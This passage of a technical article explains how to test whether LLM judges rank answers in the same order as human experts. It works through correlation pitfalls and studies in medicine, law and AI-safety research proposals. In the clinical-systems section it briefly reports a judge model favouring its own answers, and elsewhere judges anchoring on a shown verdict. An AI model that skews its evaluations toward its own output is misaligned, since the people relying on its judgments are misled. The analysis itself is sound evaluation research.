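| Stereotyping | −0.55 | −0.87 | −0.67 | −0.87 |

(The paper describes both metrics as negatively related to all the human criteria, but Harmfulness has one positive correlation.)

Amazon defines the metrics as identifying harmful content and detecting stereotypes, which suggests that higher scores are worse. The averages confirm this: on a scale from 1 to 5, every model averaged between 1.000 and 1.022 on both metrics. If 5 meant harmless, the judge would have rated almost every sentence about maths teaching as harmful as possible. A score of 1 must therefore mean that the judge found nothing wrong. The negative correlations then mean that models with more flagged responses tended to get lower human ratings, so they aren't evidence that the judge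 contradicted the human raters. The researchers left both metrics out of the judge's overall score because of their negative correlations. Reversing the scales would have made the correlations positive, but metrics that varied so little would have added almost nothing to the score.

Other reports square the correlation, which removes its sign. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2. A judge with a correlation of −0.5 passes this test, because its squared correlation is 0.25. Using such a judge may be acceptable when its scores only help estimate an average human rating, since a statistical correction based on human labels can use a reversed relationship. Using it to pick the best draft would be a serious mistake.

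The simplest way to check whether the human and judge scales run in the same direction is to take a good answer, make a ruined copy, and have both people and the judge score the two versions. If only the people or only the judge give the ruined copy the higher number, the team should first reread the rubric used for those scores. If the judge gave the ruined copy the higher number under a rubric where higher is better, the judge has made a real error.

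### Pooled scores and scores within each prompt

Once the scales run the same way, the next thing to find out is which answers the correlation compares. Take three answers to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Judge's scores | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each prompt, the judge ranks the answers exactly backwards, so $r$ is −1. Pooling all six answers gives an $r$ of +0.86, because the judge and the people both scored the second prompt's answers higher, and this large difference between prompts outweighs the small disagreements within each one.

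To remove the difference between prompts, subtract each prompt's average from its scores before correlating them. If $H_{pi}$ and $J_{pi}$ are the human and judge scores for answer $i$ to prompt $p$, the within-prompt correlation is

$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_{p,i}(J_{pi}-\bar J_p)(H_{pi}-\bar H_p)}{\sqrt{\sum_{p,i}(J_{pi}-\bar J_p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{p,i}(H_{pi}-\bar H_p)^2}}$$

where $\bar J_p$ and $\bar H_p$ are the averages for prompt $p$. In the example, the differences within prompts contribute −4 to the top of the pooled formula and the difference between prompts contributes +54. The bottom is 58, so the pooled correlation is 50/58, or 0.86.

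The opposite can also happen. If the judge scored the first prompt's answers 7, 8 and 9 and the second prompt's answers 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be +1 within each prompt but −0.86 when pooled. Such a judge might be too lenient on difficult topics and too strict on easy ones, but it would still pick the best answer to each prompt. A negative pooled correlation is therefore not enough to reject a judge that only has to choose between answers to the same prompt.

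*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given instead of collecting new human ratings, so the study is better evidence about the arithmetic of validation than about how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

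The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. The within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. To see what this meant in practice, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured when it picked one answer out of four:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{\text{judge's pick}-\text{random pick}}{\text{best answer}-\text{random pick}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery is 0% for random choice, 100% for perfect choice and negative for a judge that does worse than random. GPT-5's recovery was 21%, and it found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

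Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These shares make it possible to split the pooled correlation into two parts:

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

With $r_{\text{within}}$ at 0.27, the second part is only about 0.06. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers. If the judge had ranked the four answers to every prompt exactly backwards, the second part would have been −0.22, and the pooled correlation would still have been about +0.19. A team looking only at the pooled figure could not have told that the judge was choosing the worst answer each time.

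Ties were another reason for the low recovery. The judge gave the same score to both answers in about 67% of the pairs. When it did give different scores, it agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs that weren't tied there either. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison isn't always better. When Landesberg had judges compare all four answers in pairs, recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for GPT-5. (These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, so their recovery figures aren't comparable with the main result.)

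All five judges that scored a shared sample of 500 prompts had a higher pooled correlation than within-prompt correlation, from 0.87 against 0.70 for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 against 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. A pilot with 24 prompts used four drafts from a single model, which is closer to how developers choose between drafts. In that pilot, GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2%. The pilot used another LLM's scores as the reference, and 24 prompts are too few for a precise figure.

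Correlations between models' average scores have the same limitation. The correlation of −0.896 in *PersistBench* shows that the judge put eight models in nearly the same order as people did. It doesn't show that the judge could tell a good response from a bad one by the same model. The researchers checked individual responses separately, and the judge's score exactly matched one annotator's on about 54% of them.

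### How much could be chance

A correlation from a small sample can easily have the wrong sign. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Fisher's method first converts $r$ to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal:

$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of items. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the interval for $z$, and the inverse function, $\tanh$, converts its ends back to correlations. The method was designed for Pearson's $r$. For Spearman's $\rho$ the interval is slightly too narrow, but good enough to show whether the sign is in doubt.

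Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, provide a case where it matters. They trained a small model to write medical hypotheses, and had medical experts and an LLM judge rate the results. For feasibility, the Spearman correlation over 15 examples was −0.082. The calculation is

$$z=-0.082,\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{15-3}}=0.289,\qquad -0.082\pm1.96\times0.289=(-0.648,\;0.484)$$

which converts back to an interval from −0.57 to +0.45. The data are compatible with a judge that often ranks feasibility backwards and with one that is moderately good at it. The same calculation for the other dimensions gives intervals that are nearly as wide:

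| Dimension | Pearson's $r$ | Spearman's $\rho$ | 95% interval for $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.08 to 0.84 |
| Impact | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.00 to 0.81 |
| Originality | 0.27 | 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.64 |
| Feasibility | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.57 to 0.45 |

Pearson's $r$ for feasibility is positive (0.38), so even the sign depends on which coefficient is used. A few hypotheses that both the experts and the judge scored unusually low could cause this, because extreme scores affect Pearson's $r$ much more than $\rho$.

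These figures are weak evidence for Vasu and colleagues' suggestion that LLMs may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility, though the suggestion may be true. They don't show that the judge was worse at assessing feasibility than clarity. The two correlations differ by 0.73 on Fisher's scale, and if the estimates were independent, the difference would need to be about 0.80 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also warn that 15 examples may not be representative.

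It is better to work out the sample size before collecting labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

For $r=-0.2$, $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$ is −0.203, and $n$ comes to 194.

| True correlation | Items needed |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 782 |
| −0.2 | 194 |
| −0.3 | 85 |
| −0.5 | 29 |

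With 15 items, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a negative correlation only if the true correlation is about −0.67 or stronger. With 30 items, it must be about −0.49 or stronger. Noisy human labels reduce the chance of detection because they shrink the observed correlation.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 15 items, a correlation has to be beyond ±0.51 to be significant. If the true correlation is −0.2, any significant negative result will be at least two and a half times the true size. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem, where a small or unrepresentative pilot study can overestimate how well the judge predicts human ratings and lead a team to plan too few human reviews.

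In all these formulas, $n$ is the number of independent items. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts don't count as 200 independent items if some prompts are easier to judge than others. Landesberg accounted for this with a cluster bootstrap, which resampled whole prompts 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time. With 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the within-prompt correlation was narrow, from 0.23 to 0.30.

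Pairwise tests need an interval too. If a judge guesses on 100 independent pairs, its accuracy will usually fall between 40% and 60%. An accuracy of 44% on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a reversed ranking.

#### Several dimensions at once

Teams often test a judge on several dimensions and then notice the one with a negative correlation. Suppose there are seven dimensions and the judge's scores are unrelated to the human scores on all of them. A test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of giving a significantly negative result on any one dimension. If the dimensions are independent, the chance of at least one such result is

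$$1-0.975^7\approx0.16$$

So about one study in six would report at least one dimension as reversed when it isn't. If the team counts any negative figure, significant or not, the chance of a false reversal rises above 99%. Ratings of different dimensions are usually correlated, which lowers these chances somewhat.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple one that divides the 5% threshold by the number of dimensions, so each of the seven needs a p-value below 0.7%. This makes real reversals harder to detect. If the team can afford it, a better solution is to collect new labels for any dimension whose correlation was suspiciously negative in the first study. A correlation that is negative in both samples is much more convincing than one picked out of seven.

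#### Correlations over a few models

The study of teacher interviews has 3,560 machine-written responses, but its correlations compare the averages of only five models. Scoring more responses makes each average more precise without adding a sixth model. For the composite scores, which the paper reports as moderately aligned at $\rho=0.60$, Fisher's method gives an interval from −0.60 to +0.97. (The method is very rough with so few items.)

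Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and in ten of them $|\rho|$ is at least 0.9, so chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 8% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for two correlations of 0.90, which seems to come from an approximation intended for larger samples. Those two correlations are a single result, because Faithfulness and Correctness, the metrics behind them, rank the five models in the same order.

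The −0.87 correlation for Stereotyping is even more fragile than its sample size suggests. One model's average of 1.022 over 712 responses is equivalent to four responses with the maximum score and the rest with the minimum. The other models' averages are equivalent to two, one, one and zero maximum-score responses. The correlation therefore depends on the equivalent of eight maximum-score responses out of 3,560. Two more for GPT-5.1, which had the equivalent of none, would have changed the correlation to −0.37.

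The human averages aren't very reliable either. Each model's average comes from 12 responses, and the models interpreted different excerpts, so one model may have had easier material than another.

Even a small number of models can be informative when the correlation is very strong. For the eight models in *PersistBench*, Fisher's method gives a confidence interval from −0.98 to −0.52, so there is little doubt that the correlation is negative.

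### When the answers hardly differ

A judge can't show that it ranks answers well if people gave nearly all of them the same score. Statisticians call this a restricted range. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, give a clear example. Entity alignment means deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing, such as one film or one disease. The two researchers scored 102 pairs of records from 0 to 10, and three LLM judges scored the same pairs:

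| Pairs | Number | Spearman's $\rho$ with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 102 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Records that don't match | 52 | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| Records that match | 50 | 0.23 to 0.41 |

The judges seem to do much worse on the matching pairs, where the human scores were all high and averaged 9.8, leaving very little to rank. Over the whole sample, the judges mainly had to separate matching from non-matching pairs, which they did well. The lowest of the three correlations on matching pairs, 0.23, has an interval from −0.05 to 0.48, so with 50 pairs it isn't clearly different from zero.

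A standard formula predicts the size of this effect. If the human scores in a sample have only a fraction $u$ of their usual spread, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r_{\text{restricted}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

This assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the judge's errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If $r$ is 0.9 and the spread is a fifth of its usual size, the result is

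$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{\sqrt{1-0.81+0.04\times0.81}}\approx0.38$$

A judge that is equally good everywhere could therefore produce correlations like those for the matching pairs.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal suspected anchoring, in which the judge's output supports whatever decision it is shown, because the prompt included another system's verdict on whether the records matched. They conclude that the drop in correlation is compatible with anchoring but doesn't establish it.

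Some of the paper's other evidence for anchoring depends on which decisions should score higher. In a separate experiment, judges scored how well justified a system's decisions were, and usually gave lower scores to "match" decisions than to "no match" decisions. The paper treats this negative gap as a sign of inverted judgment, but a perfect judge could produce one too. In one setting, only about 81% of the system's matches were right, while its non-matches were randomly chosen pairs and almost always right. A judge that gave 10 to every correct decision and 0 to every wrong one would have a gap of about −1.9 there. The actual gaps were between −0.92 and +0.14. The paper's other measure, the chance that a correct decision outscores an incorrect one, is harder to dismiss, because it was as low as 0.12 in some settings, and guessing would give 0.5.

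A narrow range of human scores moves the correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it, so it can hide a real negative correlation. If the true correlation is −0.4 and the human scores have a quarter of their usual spread, the measured correlation will be only about −0.11. When almost all the human scores are identical, the sign may depend on a few exceptions. If humans give 49 answers a 5 and one answer a 4, the correlation is negative whenever the judge gives that one answer an above-average score.

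The judge's scores can also vary too little. In the interview study, the judge's Coherence metric had the strongest positive correlation (0.67) with people's overall ratings of the five models. But 59 of the 60 responses that people rated got the maximum Coherence score, so the metric was useless for telling one interpretation from another.

Selecting answers by their combined human and judge scores can create a negative correlation where there was none. If a set of 25 answers has one for each combination of a human score from 1 to 5 and a judge's score from 1 to 5, the correlation is zero. If we keep only the answers whose two scores add up to at least 8, six remain, with human and judge scores of (3, 5), (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 3), (5, 4) and (5, 5), and their correlation is −0.5. An answer with a human score of 3 is kept only if the judge gave it a 5, and vice versa. The same could happen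 when a team validates its judge on published drafts, if an editor's rating and the judge's score together decided what to publish. The team should include the rejected drafts too.

Too much variation in the labelled sample can make a judge look more useful than it is. In Landesberg's study, each prompt also had a deliberately bad fifth answer, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between the other four. The labelled sample should vary about as much as the answers the judge will have to compare. If those answers are almost equally good, a low correlation accurately reflects how little the judge can help.

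### A checklist

Before treating a negative correlation as a reversed ranking, a team should:

1. Confirm from the rubrics, and with one good and one ruined answer, that higher numbers mean better on both scales.
2. Calculate the correlation at the level of the decision. For choosing between drafts, this means the within-prompt correlation.
3. Calculate a 95% interval, using the number of independent prompts or models.
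4. Count every dimension tested, and collect new labels for any that looks reversed.
5. Plot both sets of scores to see how much they vary, and find out whether either score influenced which answers are in the sample.

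## Where judges have agreed with experts and where they have ranked against them

In medicine, where grading usually takes specialist knowledge, most published correlations between LLM judges and experts are clearly positive, so a negative one is unusual. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and compares the correlations from 13 of them, which run from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69.

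Agreement with experts tends to be higher on tasks with explicit scoring criteria. GPT-4 reached 0.92 when it graded clinical skills against criteria modelled on a practical medical exam. The lower figures come mainly from open-ended counselling and from clinical text graded on several dimensions. GPT-4o reached 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. But the name of a dimension is a poor predictor of agreement, because the highest figure, 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1, also comes from a rubric for psychological safety.

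Agreement rates follow a similar pattern. Judges and experts agreed on 89% of factual checks of hospital summaries but on only 73% of ratings of mental-health counselling. The choice of gold label can matter just as much. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Small changes to the material can also lower agreement. Claude Opus 4.6's $\kappa$ fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking.

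### Two general benchmarks and a law exam

An older and broader comparison, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), did find negative figures. It tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with existing human labels. The models are now well out of date, so the differences between tasks are more useful than the exact numbers. The table shows the highest and lowest results for the six models that nearly always answered in the requested format.

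| Dataset and subject | Measure | GPT-4o | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-natural: following instructions | $\kappa$ | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| ROSCOE-GSM8K: mathematical reasoning | $\rho$ | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Recipe generation | $\rho$ | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 |
| Topical Chat: conversation | $\kappa$ | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Medical safety | $\kappa$ | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
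| DICES-990: chatbot safety | $\kappa$ | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 |

The DICES result looks like a reversed ranking. A negative $\kappa$ means little on a numerical scale, but for yes-or-no labels $\kappa$ is negative exactly when the correlation is. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to guardrails, the training that makes models refuse sensitive requests. But refusals can't explain the negative sign, because the team replaced each invalid answer with a random one, which pulls $\kappa$ towards zero.

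Six models may appear to have judged safety in the opposite way from people only because "yes" meant safe in one set of labels and unsafe in the other. Two results fit this explanation but don't prove it. GPT-4o's −0.24 is nearly as far from zero as a typical person's agreement with the combined human label, which was only 0.27. Command R+, the weakest of the six judges overall, was also the closest to zero here. Reading a few of the conversations would show whether the labels were reversed.

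On graded scores, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But the experts and non-experts worked on different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Cong and colleagues compared experts and crowd workers on the same SummEval summaries and found that the judges agreed better with the experts.

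*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures. In that study, 54 models scored 1,994 answers that three trained annotators had also scored. Of these models, 36 reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and the best reached 0.88.

The task was easier than it sounds because both the people and the models were given the correct answer and only had to say whether the new answer matched it fully, partly or not at all. A judge can do this without knowing the subject. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached a correlation of 0.82, slightly ahead of GPT-5-chat at 0.81. The models that wrote the answers sometimes had the right documents and sometimes had none, so the answers varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. People also agreed with each other, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.80 between two annotators.

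A reference answer may help less when the judge is grading an argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles public procurement disputes. In the written part, candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. The official committee and an LLM judge both graded the models' judgments. All three models failed the written part, and the LLM judge's evaluations often diverged from the committee's.

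This study provides little evidence about ranking, because three models taking one exam are too few for a useful correlation. But the exam has a pass mark, so the level of the scores matters as well as their order.

### Whether negative results go unpublished

None of the 13 correlations in the healthcare review is negative, but published figures may give too favourable a picture because negative results can go unreported, even when nobody is dishonest. A team usually validates a judge because it wants to use one. If the first version disagrees with the experts, the team can rewrite the prompt, switch models or drop the dimension with poor agreement, and then publish only the figure for the version that worked.

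The review also uses only one correlation from each study, so it can miss dimensions where the correlation was negative. For example, DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.94 is for one of the five dimensions in its rubric.

JUDGE-BENCH is less exposed to this problem because Bavaresco and colleagues started from existing datasets and reported the results for all of them, including the poor ones. GPT-4o's average Spearman correlation there was 0.50, compared with the healthcare median of 0.69. The gap doesn't measure the size of a publication effect, because the tasks and models also differ. Still, Bavaresco and colleagues did find negative correlations when they examined many dimensions and reported every one.

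### Four clinical systems, ranked by physicians and by models

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians and LLM judges make the same comparisons between AI answers to clinical questions. US physicians had asked these questions on OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool, during one week in June 2026. Four systems answered each question: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

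A total of 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons covering 620 questions, each in their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side without the systems' names and said which was better on five dimensions. The researchers then calculated each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The main analysis used physicians who saw the answers without citations:

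| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers, again without names. Feng and colleagues ranked the four systems by each judge's verdicts and compared that ranking with the physicians', using Kendall's $\tau$. The average $\tau$ was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. For a panel that combined the judges, $\tau$ was −0.067.

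#### What −0.200 amounts to

Four systems make only six pairs. On a single dimension without ties, $\tau$ can be 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 or the negative of one of these, so −0.200 has to be an average. If it is the average over the five dimensions, there are 30 pairs in all, and each judge's figure corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs:

| Judge | Average $\tau$ | Pairs in the physicians' order | Swapped pairs |
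|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 | 11 |
| Panel | −0.067 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 | 18 |

A judge that ranked the systems at random would swap 15 pairs on average, and GPT-5.5 swapped 18. If the five dimensions were independent, random ranking would produce 18 or more swaps about 22% of the time. The physicians put OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five, so the dimensions clearly aren't independent, and this dependence makes an extreme average even more likely. The negative sign is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 would rank another set of systems backwards.

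Feng and colleagues attribute the low figure to self-preference, which was strongest for accuracy and clinical utility, but self-preference can't fully explain it. If GPT-5.5 had moved its own answers from last place to first on every dimension and otherwise agreed with the physicians, it would have swapped three pairs per dimension, or 15 in total, giving a $\tau$ of 0. At least three of the 18 swaps must therefore involve only the other systems.

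The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but GPT-5.5 must have ranked another system above it on at least one dimension. A judge that ranks the physicians' top system first agrees with them on at least three of the six pairs, so its $\tau$ for that dimension can't be below zero. GPT-5.5's $\tau$ averaged −0.200 across the dimensions.

Like the correlations in *PersistBench*, these figures compare systems, not individual answers. The team released the questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can calculate how often each judge preferred the worse answer.

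#### How far to trust the physicians' ranking

The physicians often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step on the five-point scale about three quarters of the time. The weighted $\kappa$ was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of this noise, and first and last place are clear, but the middle places are less certain. On accuracy, Claude and Gemini are only 0.6 points apart, yet reversing them lowers a judge's $\tau$ as much as reversing two systems 20 points apart.

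Some of GPT-5.5's low ranking may reflect a preference for fuller answers. It wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. In the few where its answer was longer, its win difference was above zero on all five dimensions, though clearly so only on completeness. A judge that didn't share this preference for fuller answers would rank GPT-5.5 higher without favouring its own writing.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. The results were in the same direction among physicians with no OpenEvidence account, which is reassuring. But Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which 12 physicians from one institution rated general-purpose models above specialised tools on several dimensions, so a judge that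 contradicts one group of physicians may agree with another.

The judges didn't work under ideal conditions either. Feng and colleagues set the models to "minimal" thinking, gave them a one-line definition of each dimension, and told them to call a tie only when two answers were truly indistinguishable. Physicians comparing Gemini and Claude on accuracy rated the two about equal in roughly 45% of cases. The researchers call the judges overconfident because their win differences were more extreme than the physicians', but the instruction to avoid ties would by itself make them more extreme.

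#### Why the panel did worse than two of its members

Teams often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. In the healthcare review, panels were among the best performers, and a panel of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek agreed with experts on 90% of items about lung cancer care. Here, however, the panel swapped 16 pairs, while Gemini alone swapped 8 and Claude alone swapped 11.

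Averaging can't remove a mistake the judges share. A judge with extreme scores can also outweigh two moderate ones, and GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers could have affected the panel in this way. A team should therefore validate the panel itself, because good results for some members don't guarantee a good result for the whole.

### TASTE: predicting which research proposals experts prefer

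*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A physician can look up the answer to a clinical question, but these preferences can't be checked that way. Opinions about a proposal depend partly on predictions about future AI systems, and it may take years to find out who was right.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team showed it 93 proposals by human researchers, had it work out what questions might have prompted them, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote three proposals for each of the final 45 questions, 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded them.

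#### From 53% to 77% agreement

For each question, four researchers separately scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured label quality by checking how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

| Labels | Comparisons | Agreement |
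|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Final benchmark | 85 | 77% |

Agreement on the first set of labels was 53%, barely better than a coin toss, so no judge could have done well against them. After discussion, agreement across all the labels was slightly lower. It reached 68% only among the labels that researchers still held with strong confidence. Agreement among confident labels had been 59% before discussion, and with so few comparisons, the rise could be chance.

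Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But an hour's conversation is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

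The last step raised agreement to 77%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore picked one score at random for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair, and checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

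The 77% is an estimate of how well a researcher would do, and a judge could in principle beat it. If the gold labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, each must be right about 87% of the time to agree on 77% of pairs. A perfect judge would then match the gold labels about 87% of the time. The labels are good enough to detect a competent judge, though they cover only pairs that somebody had a strong opinion about.

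#### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, each at its highest reasoning-effort setting. Accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Several models that do very well on other tests scored close to 50%.

An accuracy of 41% corresponds to a $\tau$ of −0.18, which might suggest that the weakest judge ranked proposals backwards. Against guessing, however, the result is

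$$z=\frac{0.41-0.50}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/92}}\approx-1.7$$

A judge that guessed would score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because a single unusual proposal can affect up to ten pairs. If the 92 pairs were only as informative as 50 independent pairs, $z$ would be about −1.3.

The number of models matters even more. If 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the lowest score would average about 40% and the highest about 60%, which is almost exactly the range in the study. This comparison is approximate, because the models judged the same pairs and the team averaged each model's accuracy over two prompts. So the scores alone are weak evidence that the lowest-scoring model ranks backwards or that the highest-scoring one has much skill.

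Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 has skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Both tests used the same 92 pairs, so their results are not independent.

Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed most tended to be the least accurate, even though Baig and colleagues had averaged over both orders. Showing the models the researchers' rubric helped most of them. Adding examples of researchers' preferences helped only some, and the models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

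#### Two proposals for the same question

Fable 5's 60% conceals a large difference between two kinds of pair. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it was right 69% of the time. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, subtraction gives its result on the other 18 pairs:

$$0.60\times92-0.69\times74\approx4$$

The judge got 4 of the 18 pairs right, or 22%. A judge guessing at random would do that badly or worse only about 1.5% of the time. This is a stronger sign of a reversed ranking than the 41%, and it concerns the decision a researcher is most likely to hand to a judge, namely which of several answers to one question to pursue. The result needs particular caution because there are only 18 pairs, some of them share proposals, and the subgroup was singled out after the results were in.

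Baig and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the models focused too much on how well a proposal answered its question. The rubric given to both the researchers and the models said not to focus on this. Yet the question seemed to drive the verdict in 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs, compared with 5% for pairs about different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs out of 18. That supports the explanation, but 18 pairs are too few to show that the change solves the problem.

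The selection of proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 graded drafts and discarded the weaker ones before any researcher saw them. If other models grade similarly, this filter removed many of the differences they could have detected and would have left those that affect researchers' judgments but not a model's. As with any restricted range, this would push accuracy towards 50% without reversing the ranking.

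#### Whether the comparison was fair

Readers of the study objected that the researchers and the models had worked under different conditions. The researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, and only their confident judgments after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance. The models had no discussion. Both also worked faster than people normally do when forming a considered opinion on a research plan. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote at most a few thousand words without searching the web.

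The benchmark's makers replied that a capable reasoning model should be able to make better use of extra thinking time than of a scripted imitation of a conversation, and pointed to Fable 5's improvement. But they accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, a narrower claim that fits the data. It is still unclear whether several models would gain from debating the proposals, and the clinical panel is a reason not to assume that they would.

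Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, a score is significantly below chance at the 5% level only if the model gets 36 or fewer right (about 39%), and repeated proposals make even that threshold too lenient. A rerun also adds models without adding pairs, so a few odd labels that lower one model's score may well lower the others' too.

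Poor results on TASTE don't mean that models lack research ability in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental compute, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In those tasks, a model could run an experiment and find out that its idea was wrong. A judge of proposals gets no such feedback, and it is scored on agreement with people who often disagree with each other.

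A larger set of proposals would make it easier to tell a reversed ranking from guessing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, with reviewers' soundness scores as the labels. An accuracy of 45% would be 3.3 standard errors below chance on 1,099 independent pairs, but less than one standard error below chance on 92.

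## Testing whether the judge rewards style, length or its own writing

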